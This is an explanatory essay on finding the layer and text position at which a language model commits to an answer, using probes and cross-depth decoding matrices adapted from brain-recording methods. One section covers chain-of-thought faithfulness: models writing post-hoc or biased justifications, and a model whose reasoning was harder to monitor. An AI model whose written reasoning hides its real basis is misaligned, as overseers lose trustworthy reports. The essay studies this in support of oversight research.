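# Locating when a language model commits to an answer by decoding across its layers

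## Layers, probes and chains of thought

A language model is a program that continues a text, and it answers a question by writing the answer as the continuation. One test question in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The right answer is yes, because Mbappe is a footballer and footballers do go into tackles with their studs showing. The prompt asks the model to explain its thinking first and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The model then writes a few sentences of reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), and picks one of two options.

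A language model may settle on its answer while it writes out its reasoning, or it may already have the answer by the end of the prompt. In the second case, the written reasoning explains a choice it did not cause. Readers often cannot tell the two cases apart from the finished text, so researchers train small classifiers to predict the eventual answer from the numbers the model computes before each word. Such a classifier can show how early the answer can be read from these numbers. With more work, it can also show whether the model keeps the answer in the same format across stages of its computation or repeatedly re-encodes it.

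### How a model produces a token

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the result.

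Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* is one of many works that write this as a single line, here in slightly simpler notation:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + u(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream at one token after layer ℓ, and u(ℓ) is the update that layer ℓ computes from the state below it. Applied from the bottom of the stack to the top layer L, the rule gives

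h(L) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)

so the final state is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written since. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the same sum with the attention and perceptron updates kept apart. (Both versions leave out a rescaling step that real models apply along the way.)

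Because each layer only adds to a running sum, whatever layer 5 wrote is still present at layer 20 unless a later update cancels it. This is a reason to expect an answer to keep the same format across layers. But a later layer can also change the format by adding an update that removes the answer from one direction in the vector space and puts it back along another. The architecture permits both, so we have to measure a given model to find out which it does.

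After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and picks the next token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model does a new one for every token it writes.

A researcher can look for the moment of commitment along two axes: depth (the layer within a single forward pass) and position (the place in the text). If a model with 28 layers writes 100 tokens of reasoning, there are 2,800 combinations of layer and position at which to look for the answer. The last token of the prompt, which we call the pre-CoT position, is especially important because the model has by then seen the whole question and written nothing. In the Mbappe prompt, it is the colon after "step by step".

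The word "early" is ambiguous here because people use it for both layers and token positions. A model might hold its answer at the pre-CoT position, before any reasoning, but form it only in the upper layers of that forward pass. Or it might need three hundred tokens of reasoning before any layer holds the answer.

The axes also differ in the computation they allow. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention at layer 10 can read layer 9's output at earlier tokens, but layer 10 cannot use anything computed at layer 20. Results from higher layers can reach lower ones only through the text. Each token the model writes enters the next pass at the bottom, where every layer can then process it. A chain of thought therefore lets the model carry out a computation with too many sequential steps for one pass, though the model does not need it for this purpose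 when the question fits within one pass.

### Linear probes

The usual tool for finding an answer inside a model is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. To predict a yes-or-no answer from the pre-CoT position, Cox and colleagues took 1,000 questions for each of their tasks and set half aside for testing. For each question, they saved the residual stream at that position, let the model finish, and used its final answer as the label, whether or not it was correct. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict the output of short programs, uses the correct answer as the label instead, so the two kinds of label differ whenever the model makes a mistake.

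For a state h, the probe computes the score

w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it measures how far the state lies along the direction w; b is a constant that shifts every score by the same amount. Training means choosing w and b so that yes states score high and no states score low. Many researchers do this by minimising prediction error on the training questions. Cox and colleagues used a shortcut: they averaged the yes states, averaged the no states, and took the difference between the two averages as w. (Their score is the cosine of the angle between h and w, a variant that ignores the length of h.)

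The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were not used to train it. This step is important because each vector has thousands of entries and there are only 500 training questions, so a linear probe can often classify every training question correctly even when the labels are random.

A common summary of the test scores is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two yes questions score 2.1 and 0.4, and two no questions score 0.9 and −1.3. The yes question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so b has no effect on it. Small departures from 0.5 can easily be due to chance. With 250 questions of each kind in the test set, a useless direction will have an AUC between about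 0.45 and 0.55 nineteen times in twenty.

A good score shows that the state contains information about the answer, but the probe may have detected something correlated with the answer rather than the answer itself. Barez and colleagues also warn that more elaborate probes may compute the answer themselves from other information in the state. Keeping the probe linear reduces that risk, as does a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and checks how much better the probe does on the real ones.

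To cover all the layers, researchers usually train a new probe at each one. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes such sweeps as one of the two standard ways to choose a layer, the other being to pick one near the middle by rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues also fit a separate classifier at every layer. The result is a curve of AUC or accuracy against depth. A flat, high curve shows that the answer stays readable, but not whether it is represented the same way at each layer. If yes and no states differed along one direction at layer 10 and an unrelated one at layer 20, separately trained probes could still reach 0.95 at both layers, and the curve would look the same as if the direction had never changed. Checking whether the direction changes requires testing the layer-10 probe, unaltered, at layer 20.

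### Decodable, usable, committed

An answer is *decodable* at some layer and position if an outside probe can recover it from the state there. Decodability depends on both the state and the probe. The decoded information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by the rest of the model, a possibility Barez and colleagues mention.

An answer is *usable* when the model's own remaining layers can turn it into output. Chen and colleagues call this Readiness, and built their study around the distinction between it and Availability. To test for Readiness, they move a state into a second prompt, with the program removed, and let the remaining layers run. If the right answer comes out, those layers could use what was in the state. They point out that later computation can still alter a usable answer before the model produces its output.

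An answer is *committed* when the model represents it, that representation drives the output, and the answer no longer changes during the rest of the model's normal processing, meaning processing without outside interference. A researcher may still be able to overturn a committed answer by steering (adding a chosen direction to the residual stream) or by replacing the chain of thought with a misleading one. Cox and colleagues separate the question of whether an answer has formed before the reasoning from whether something can override it afterwards, which seems right.

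A probe can decode an answer with high confidence before the model has committed to it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason at length, was given a multiple-choice question about what the line `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, for a tuple that begins with "abcd". The line prints the first item in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3, where `print` needs parentheses. A probe on the model's internal states predicted the Python 2 answer from the start, and its confidence rose to 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 of its reasoning, the model considered the difference between the two versions and corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction changed too.

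In another example from the same paper, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% from the first step. The reading stayed steady while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. This looks much more like commitment. But a steady reading meets only two parts of the definition, because it does not show that the state the probe reads drives the output. A researcher has to intervene on the state and check whether the answer changes to show that.

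Checking that an answer is stable along the text also takes some care. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer after every sentence of their reasoning and looked for the last point at which it changed. Answers often flipped for a step or two and then flipped back, so a couple of matching answers in a row are weak evidence that the model has settled on one.

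### Faithful reasoning and the people who rely on it

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning the model writes for an answer that was already fixed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, state that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, so an early answer does not by itself show that the reasoning is unfaithful.

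Much of the experimental history begins with Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made it answer at once, a procedure now often called forced answering. On three sets of school-level science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. In the same year, Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that models wrote convincing justifications for the biased answers.

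These tests examine only the model's outputs. Forced answering runs the whole model on a shortened text, so it can locate an answer by its position in the text but not by layer. As Boppana and colleagues note, it also gives the model a few extra forward passes, in which it can combine information it had not yet turned into an answer.

When a model commits to an answer matters in practice because AI companies now oversee their models partly by reading their reasoning, usually with a second model that flags anything suspicious. If the first model decided before it began writing, the text may leave out the reasons for its decision. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for such monitoring, including that the text reflects the computation the model performed. Monitoring doesn't strictly require perfect faithfulness.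 Under the definition in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), it is enough that someone can detect the property of interest from what the model writes. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating information. The model can also do more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that it succeeds half the time this way on tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of auditing a model that go beyond reading its chain of thought.

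## Temporal generalization in brain recordings

Neuroscientists who study perception, memory and speech record the brain's activity many times a second and try to work out what it represents at each moment. Two common methods record from outside the head. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Surgeons can also implant electrodes in the brain. In each case, one moment of the recording is a list of numbers, one per sensor. Researchers can train a decoder (their word for a probe) on these lists to tell, for example, whether a person has just heard an expected sound or a surprising one.

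Training a new decoder at every moment shows when the information is present, but not whether the same pattern of activity carries it throughout. To check this, King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, describe a method they call temporal generalization, in which a decoder trained at one moment is tested, unchanged, at all the others. A few laboratories had already tried the idea, and King and Dehaene compared nine published examples with simulations of what different brain processes should look like.

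### The procedure

The researcher first cuts the recording into trials and lines them up on a shared event, such as the start of a sound, so that 200 milliseconds (ms) means the same delay in every trial. At each time t, a linear decoder with weights w(t) then learns to separate two conditions. The researcher applies those weights to the activity x(t′) at every other time t′ and records how well the scores separate the conditions:

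G(t, t′) = AUC of the scores w(t)·x(t′)

The results fill a square table, the temporal generalization matrix. King and Dehaene put training time on the vertical axis and testing time on the horizontal one. The diagonal, where training and testing times are equal, is the ordinary decoding curve. Each row contains one decoder's scores across the trial and shows when the pattern it learned is present. A one-second trial sampled 50 times a second needs 50 decoders and yields 2,500 scores.

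King and Dehaene insist on held-out trials for the whole matrix, including the off-diagonal entries. Brain signals change little from one sample to the next, so a decoder tested on its own training trials a few milliseconds later would be tested on almost the same data. They also prefer the AUC to plain accuracy. The whole signal may drift up or down between two moments, and a decoder with a fixed threshold may then put every trial in the same category. Its accuracy drops to 50% even if the two conditions are still perfectly separated. A uniform shift in the scores does not change the AUC.

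Some geometry helps in reading the numbers. Let d(t) be the difference between the average activity in the two conditions at time t. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the best decoder points along d(t). When the researcher tests it at t′, its expected score is

AUC = Φ(s cos θ / √2)

where s is the length of d(t′) divided by σ, θ is the angle between d(t) and d(t′), and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With s = 2, a pattern that has not turned at all gives an AUC of 0.92. A turn of 60 degrees lowers it to 0.76, and at 90 degrees the decoder is guessing. At 180 degrees the AUC is 0.08, because the decoder now ranks nearly every pair of trials the wrong way round.

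### What the shapes mean

In one MEG experiment, people heard four identical sounds followed by a fifth that was either the same or different. From about 100 to 400 ms after the fifth sound, decoders could distinguish the two cases, but each worked only near the time at which it was trained. The high scores therefore lay in a narrow band along the diagonal of the temporal generalization matrix. This suggests a dynamic code, in which the information passes from one pattern of brain activity to the next.

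The same people also responded to a rarer kind of surprise, an unexpected sequence of five sounds. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014) reports that this produced a sustained state lasting several hundred milliseconds. A decoder trained early in that period still worked late in it, and vice versa, so the high scores filled a square, the pattern characteristic of a stable code.

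In a third pattern, the decoder works when the stimulus appears, fails for a while, and works again later. The matrix then has patches of high scores away from the diagonal. King and Dehaene interpret this as reactivation, the return of an earlier pattern of brain activity. In their examples, it occurs when a second stimulus appears or when the first one disappears. In their simulations, the chain, the sustained code and the reactivated code had the same scores on the diagonal and differed only off it.

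Scores can also fall reliably below 0.5, the chance level. Carlson and colleagues trained a decoder on recordings from an image's onset to identify where on a screen the image had appeared. When they applied it to recordings from the moment the image vanished, it tended to give the wrong position because the pattern had returned with its sign reversed. In a below-chance region, unlike one at chance, the information is still present along the same line. King and Dehaene listed the cause of such reversals as an open question.

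A low score off the diagonal doesn't always mean the code has changed. Suppose the pattern keeps its direction while its strength falls from s = 2 to s = 1. The early decoder's AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.76, just as it would after a 60-degree turn at full strength. The diagonal score at the later moment distinguishes the two cases. A decoder trained and tested at that moment also reaches only 0.76 if the signal has weakened, but reaches 0.92 if the pattern has turned. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, a study of how the brain represents the orientation of visual stimuli, counts a code as dynamic only where the off-diagonal score is significantly below the diagonal scores at both the training time and the testing time.

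The direction of transfer also matters. In King and Dehaene's simulation of slowly growing activity, decoders trained on the strong late signal did better on the weak early signal than early-trained decoders did on the late one, because noisy training data give poor weights. Failure in one direction may therefore reflect a badly trained decoder rather than a changed code. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation*, which examines recordings from electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe, infers a changed code only when transfer fails in both directions and each decoder succeeds at the time it was trained on.

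### Typing a sentence from memory

Language production is a good test of the method because the brain has to prepare several items at once but produce them in order. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 skilled typists, 20 with MEG and 20 with EEG (five did both). The typists read a Spanish sentence one word at a time, held it in memory for 1.5 seconds, and typed it without seeing the letters appear. The 128 sentences were five to eight words long.

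The researchers trained linear decoders for letters, syllables, words and contexts (a word together with the sentence before it). They treated letters as categories. For the other three levels, the decoders predicted the vectors that computer models of text assign to each item. Typists saw each sentence several times, so the researchers kept all repetitions of a sentence together in either the training data or the test data.

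Decoding was reliable but weak. At its best, the MEG decoder for a word's first letter was 8.1 percentage points above chance, and predictions for words correlated with the true values at 0.17. A key press lasted 103 ms on average, yet decoders could read the letter from 480 ms before the press until 640 ms after the release. They could sometimes read up to five successive letters at once.

If the brain used the same code for all five letters, their patterns would add together and it would have trouble telling which came next. The matrices for letters are diagonal, so a letter's pattern keeps changing as its key press approaches and passes, which may be how the brain avoids this problem. While a typist presses the "o" in "con", a decoder trained on activity at the moment of a press detects "o", and one trained on activity shortly before a press detects "n". When the researchers also tested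 decoders on neighbouring letters, they found a set of parallel diagonals, one for each letter.

All four levels had diagonal matrices, and the bands were wider for larger units:

| Unit | How long it was decodable | How long the decoder trained at its onset worked |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1.1 s | 280 ms |
| Syllable | 1.4 s | 320 ms |
| Word | 2.8 s | 360 ms |
| Context | 3 s | 780 ms |

Comparing these two durations is a common way to measure how dynamic a code is, and *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* uses the same comparison for heard speech. Here every unit stayed decodable several times longer than any one decoder kept working. The second column also rises with the size of the unit, and Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between this duration and the level of language. Most of the rise is between words and context,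 though. Letters, syllables and words differ by only 80 ms, while the context decoder lasts more than twice as long as the word decoder. Part of that jump may come from how the researchers defined context. Two successive words share most of the sentence before them, so their context values are likely to be similar, and a decoder could appear to be still decoding one context when it is decoding the next. The EEG recordings gave the same ordering with more noise (a correlation of 0.39).

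### Inside small patches of cortex

An MEG sensor picks up activity from many brain regions at once. A diagonal matrix could therefore arise if information about the letter passed from one region to the next and each region represented it with a different fixed pattern. Ruling this out requires recordings from a single small area.

*Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from two people who could not speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Each had four implanted arrays of 64 electrodes, and each array covered a square of cortex 3.2 mm wide. Six of the eight arrays were in motor areas and two were in Broca's area, a frontal region associated with language. The participants saw sentences on a screen and tried to say them, in some trials only mouthing the words. Together they attempted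 about 20,400 sentences, containing 394,000 phonemes (single speech sounds).

The researchers trained decoders at each time step from 7.5 seconds before the onset of a phoneme, syllable or word to 5 seconds after it. The matrices were again diagonal. On average a decoder kept working for 1.03 seconds for phonemes, 1.64 for syllables and 2.45 for words. A decoder trained one second before a unit's onset failed one second after it, though other decoders could still read the unit then. The activity under individual arrays also gave diagonal matrices, so the code changes within patches a few millimetres across, and movement of information between distant regions cannot explain the whole effect.

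The evidence is stronger for the motor areas than for Broca's area. Gadonneix and colleagues report diagonals in all eight arrays, but phoneme decoding had no significant peak in one of the two arrays in Broca's area. Their plots for single arrays outline scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the matrix's average. Because this threshold is relative to each matrix, a plot can outline a region even when all the scores are low. The study had only two participants, both severely ill, so it is hard to know how far the exact durations apply to other people.

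The durations are also much longer than those for typing, at over a second for a phoneme compared with 280 ms for a letter. The two studies used different criteria and different kinds of recording, and a phoneme in this slow, effortful speech lasted 326 ms on average, about three times as long as a key press. Errors in timing the phonemes may also contribute, because they would widen the band. A computer logs each key press exactly, whereas Gadonneix and colleagues had to use a speech-decoding model to estimate when each phoneme began.

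### Variable timing and brain rhythms

Standard decoding relies on the same thing happening at the same delay in every trial. *Dissociable Components of Information Encoding in Human Perception* (Vidaurre, Cichy and Woolrich, 2021) attributes this to training the decoders with one set of weights for all trials at a given time point. But the delay varies, because people recognise some images faster than others and their attention wanders.

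To see what variable timing does to a matrix, take a chain of brief patterns at right angles to one another. Let pₖ(t) be the fraction of trials in which pattern k is active at time t. The decoder trained at t learns a blend of the patterns in those proportions, and the signal it finds at t′ is proportional to

Σₖ pₖ(t) pₖ(t′)

If the timing is the same in every trial, no pattern is active at both 200 and 300 ms, so the sum for those two times is zero. If the timing varies, a pattern may be active at 200 ms in some trials and at 300 ms in others. The sum is then positive and the decoder transfers between the two times, although no pattern lasted 100 ms in any trial. In King and Dehaene's simulation, variable onsets smoothed the matrix both horizontally and vertically. By the same reasoning, if the timing varies by as much as the length of the whole chain, the band should spread until it is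 hard to tell from the square that a stable code produces.

This makes a diagonal safer to interpret than a square, since variable timing tends to hide a chain and is unlikely to create one. Variable timing is also another possible explanation for the wide bands of larger units, because the moment a typist settles the content of a phrase probably varies more, relative to the key press, than the moment a finger prepares to move.

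One remedy is to estimate the timing of each trial. Vidaurre and colleagues analysed MEG recordings of 15 people who each saw 118 images 30 times. They replaced the usual 250 decoders, one per time point, with eight that are always used in the same order but can switch at different times in different trials. The switching times differed significantly between animate and inanimate objects and between objects of different sizes. An ordinary decoder applied at a fixed delay may therefore be partly detecting how quickly the brain processes an image. *Spatiotemporally resolved multivariate pattern analysis for M/EEG* (Higgins, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2022) presents a related model that infers the activity patterns and their timing together, and reports that it predicts stimuli at least as well as more widely used methods. This approach requires the extra assumption that every trial passes through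 the same stages in the same order.

Vidaurre and colleagues also offer an answer to King and Dehaene's question about reversals. Much of the MEG signal they studied was a rhythm of 6 to 8 cycles per second. A wave changes sign every half cycle, so a decoder trained at a peak will get the wrong answer in the next trough. When they isolated the rhythm, scores in one participant fell below baseline 25 to 75 ms away from the diagonal, which they attribute to this half-cycle flip. When they added back the slow, non-rhythmic part of the signal, the scores showed what looked like reactivation. The rhythm first pushed the score down, and the slower signal raised it again as the rhythm's effect faded. Together, the two components accounted for more than 96% of the variation in the curves they examined. A dip followed by a recovery is therefore not enough to establish reactivation, though they do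 not rule out that some such effects reflect it.

### How the code changed

Even with perfect timing, a failed transfer reveals little about what replaced the old pattern. Some sensors may have stopped carrying the information while others started, or the same sensors may now carry it in different proportions. *Temporal evolution of Neural Codes* uses simulations to show that different processes can produce matrices that look the same. For example, activity that grows stronger in the same units can look like activity that spreads to new ones, and a code concentrated in a few units can look like one distributed over many.

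Successful transfer can also be misleading. When the signal is strong (s = 4 in the formula above), rotating the pattern by 45 degrees lowers the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.977. The matrix would still show a nearly perfect square, and a reader might conclude that the code had not changed.

The paper's proposal is to examine the decoders' weights alongside their scores. It uses two measures. The rotation angle θ comes from the cosine similarity of the weights at two times,

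cos θ = w(t)·w(t′) / (|w(t)| |w(t′)|)

and the feature density α captures whether a decoder draws on many features or only a few. For a simple case, take two sensors with weights (1, 0). If the first sensor's weight doubles, the weights become (2, 0) and the angle stays at zero. If the second sensor joins in equally, they become (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees, and the decoder now relies on two sensors.

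A decoder's weights depend on the noise as well as the signal. When noise is correlated between sensors, a good decoder may give weight to a sensor that carries no information, in order to subtract the noise it shares with an informative one. Higgins and colleagues therefore warn that the weights need not resemble the underlying brain activity. A change in the noise alone could rotate the weights, so a large angle between the weights at two times is better evidence that the brain's code changed when decoding also fails to transfer between those times.

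## How decoding across layers works, with a worked example

A researcher can run the same kind of test on a language model by using the layers of a forward pass in place of the moments of a recording. They train a probe at each layer and test it at every layer, then arrange the scores in a cross-depth matrix, with the training layer on the vertical axis and the testing layer on the horizontal. Squares, bands and reversals mean roughly what they mean in brain recordings, but layers differ from moments in ways that make some of these shapes weaker evidence than they seem.

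### The procedure

Suppose a model has 28 layers, and the researcher wants to know how it represents its eventual yes-or-no answer at the pre-CoT position.

1. Run the model on every question and save the residual stream at that position after each layer. Let the model finish, and use its final answer as the label.
2. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set, with all 28 states from a question on the same side.
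3. At each layer i, train a linear probe with weights w(i) on the training questions.
4. Use that probe to score the test questions at every layer j, and enter the AUC of the scores w(i)·h(j) in the matrix as G(i, j).
5. Shuffle the labels many times to see how far the scores stray from 0.5 by chance.

Only 28 probes are needed to produce 784 scores. The 28 scores on the diagonal are the ordinary curve that a layer-by-layer sweep gives.

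As with held-out trials in brain recordings, the same questions have to be held out at every layer. A probe that has memorised a training question at layer 10 would probably still classify it correctly at layer 11, which could produce a band of high accuracy along the diagonal unrelated to the answer. For the same reason, all rewordings of a question should be on the same side of the split.

The last step corrects for testing 784 cells. At the usual 5% level, about 39 of them would look significant even if no layer held any information about the answer. Brain researchers have the same problem with time points and sensors, and many use a cluster-based permutation test, which *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) describes in detail. To adapt the test to layers, the researcher marks every cell whose AUC differs from 0.5 by more than a chosen amount.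 They join marked cells that touch into clusters, keeping those above and below 0.5 separate, and add up the differences from 0.5 in each cluster. They then shuffle the labels among the questions, retrain all the probes, rebuild the matrix and record the largest cluster total. After 1,000 shuffles, a cluster in the real matrix is significant at the 5% level if its total is larger than the largest total from at least 950 of the shuffles.

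Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, used a very similar procedure to study how three language models represent Greek word order. They divided the sentences into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. They used a permutation test, with 1,000 permutations and a stricter 1% significance level, to check whether the AUC differed from 0.5.

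The test gives one p-value for a whole cluster and none for the cells inside it, so a significant cluster that begins at layer 12 does not show that the answer appears at layer 12. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* recommends concluding only that the two conditions differ, not that there is a significant cluster between one point and another. Rousselet discusses an earlier simulation in which this kind of test put the start of an effect too early in more than 20% of runs, though its typical error was to put it too late.

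Correcting each cell separately would not solve the problem. Rousselet points out that an effect starts where its sustained absence is followed by its sustained presence, and a series of single-point tests never compares the two. In his simulations, an algorithm that looks directly for the best place to divide a series did better. Identifying the layer at which a model settles on its answer requires a similar method in addition to the matrix.

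### Deriving an entry and working the numbers

Let d(j) be the average yes state at layer j minus the average no state. Assume individual states scatter around their class averages with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. This noise is variation between questions, because a language model computes essentially the same state each time it gets the same prompt. In a brain recording, the noise would also include variation between repeats of the same trial.

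Now take one yes question and one no question at layer j and subtract the no score from the yes score. The gap is w(i)·d(j) on average. Each score has a variance of |w(i)|², so the gap has a variance of 2|w(i)|². The AUC is the chance that the gap is positive:

G(i, j) = Φ( w(i)·d(j) / (|w(i)| √2) )

This is the formula already used for brain recordings, written with the probe's weights in place of an angle. Doubling every weight doesn't change the result, because the formula depends only on the probe's direction.

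Consider four layers and a residual stream with just two dimensions. The class differences are (2, 0) at layer A, (2, 2) at B, (0, 2) at C and (−2, 0) at D, and each layer's probe points along its own difference. The formula gives this matrix:

| Trained at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C | Tested at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
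| C | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The diagonal alone would suggest that very little happens. The answer is easy to read at all four layers, and slightly easier at B.

The probe from A scores as well at B as it does at A, because B keeps everything A had along the first dimension. The probe from B scores only 0.84 at A. The dot product of the two differences is 4 in both cases, but the formula divides it by the length of the probe's weights, which is 2 for A and 2.83 for B. B's probe weights both dimensions equally, and at A the second one contributes only noise. The angle between the two directions is 45 degrees whichever probe is tested, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the stronger signal at B and doesn't show that information flows more easily one way.

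B's own probe reaches 0.98, so B contains information that A's probe does not detect. A reader who looked only at A's row would not see this and might conclude that A and B represent the answer identically.

A probe trained on layer A scores only 0.50 on layer C, and the reverse is also true, although each layer's own probe reaches 0.92, so the format has changed completely between them. Layer B's probe transfers fairly well to both. A dynamic code can therefore look stable from each layer to the next even when the first and last layers share no common format.

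A's probe scores 0.08 at D because the two groups of questions have swapped sides along the same line. Reversing the probe's sign would bring the score back to 0.92.

### Questions that settle at different layers

The formula treats all questions with the same answer alike. A real test set probably mixes easy questions, whose answers form at a low layer, with harder ones, whose answers form at a higher layer or haven't settled by the time the reasoning starts.

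Suppose that by layer 15 the model has settled half of the questions. Among these, yes questions score +1 on average and no questions −1. The other half carry no signal, so their average score is 0 whatever the eventual answer. If the researcher draws one yes question and one no question at random, both are settled a quarter of the time and the AUC for such pairs is 0.92. Half the time only one is settled, which gives 0.76. In the remaining quarter neither is, and the probe guesses. Overall,

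0.25 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 0.74

The researcher would get the same AUC of 0.74 if every question carried a weak signal, with average scores of about +0.45 for yes questions and −0.45 for no questions. The AUC is therefore consistent with two very different claims about commitment: that the model has decided half of the questions, or that it leans slightly towards an answer on all of them. Plotting the scores may not help much either, because with this much noise the settled yes questions, centred on 1, and the unsettled ones, centred on 0, merge into a single hump.

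The mixture of settled and unsettled questions can also make sudden changes look gradual across layers. If no questions are settled at layer 5, half are settled at layer 15 and all are settled at layer 25, the values on the matrix's diagonal rise from 0.50 to 0.74 to 0.92, even though each question may have switched at a single layer. Variable timing has a similar effect in brain recordings.

One remedy is to group the questions by something measured independently of the probe, such as how consistently the model gives the same answer when it reasons several times, and compute a matrix for each group. Grouping them by the probe's own scores would be circular. Another remedy is to write many rewordings of each question and average their scores, which reduces the noise enough to examine each question separately.

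### A square is partly the default

Brain activity tends to fade unless something sustains it, so a pattern that lasts half a second needs an explanation. Information in a residual stream persists across layers without anything sustaining it, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream's dimensions to memory.

The class difference follows the same additive rule as the stream:

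d(ℓ) = d(ℓ − 1) + e(ℓ)

where e(ℓ) is layer ℓ's average update on yes questions minus its average update on no questions. If the layers above 10 respond identically to both kinds of question, e(ℓ) is zero and the difference at layer 10 reaches the top of the stack unchanged. Something similar holds for any small disturbance δ to the stream. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes a block's effect on it as δ + Jδ, where J describes how the block's own computation responds. Even if J is zero, δ passes through.

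If the four layers in the worked example were consecutive, B would have added (0, 2), C would have added (−2, 0) and D would have added (−2, −2). B's update leaves the old direction in place. C's update cancels it, and the reversal at D requires another large update that depends on the answer. Later layers have to make updates that depend on the answer to produce a band or a below-chance region, but a square can appear even if they ignore the answer. A square is therefore weak evidence that later layers maintain or use the answer.

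The strength of this default depends on how much information real models erase. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of erasure, including neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which may therefore remove whatever they detect. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a later study of a small model in which several attention heads removed information that a head in the first layer had written.

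Larger models appear to erase mostly in their lower half. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the angle between each layer's update and the existing stream in Llama 3.1 70B, mainly on ten school mathematics problems. Apart from a short stretch near the bottom, updates in the first half tended to point against the stream. Around the middle, they began to reinforce it. They also became much smaller relative to the stream until the last few layers. A square in the upper half is therefore less surprising than one that spans the whole model. However, the angle is measured against the whole stream, so a layer could reinforce most of it while erasing the answer.

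*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measures how much of a direction written at one layer survives to the output, which is closer to what a probe needs. In a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about a tenth of a direction written before the second layer survived, compared with up to eight tenths of one written in the last third. If we treat these shares as cosines and hold the signal's strength constant, a probe that scores 0.92 where it was trained would score about 0.56 at the output in the first case and up to 0.87 in the second. Oskin attributes the loss of early directions to the first two layers, which move the input token's information off its original axis.

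A probe trained at one layer can work at many others. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained probes to read numbers from Llama 1B at one layer and tested them at all the others. It found only minor shifts in format between layers. Probes trained on all layers but one came close to 100% accuracy on the layer left out. However, these numbers are in the prompt from the start, whereas the model has to compute an answer before any layer can pass it on.

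### Drifting scale, offset and noise

Adding updates also tends to make the stream longer unless they systematically point against it, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. In its experiments, streams in standard models became up to 120 times as long as those in an architecture designed to prevent this growth.

As in brain recordings, adding the same amount to every score can sharply lower accuracy at a fixed threshold without changing the AUC. Multiplying every state by the same positive number can have the same effect. If scores for yes and no questions average +1 and −1 at the training layer, a threshold of zero classifies 84% of the questions correctly. If every score is 3 higher at a later layer, accuracy at the same threshold falls to 51%, while the AUC stays at 0.92.

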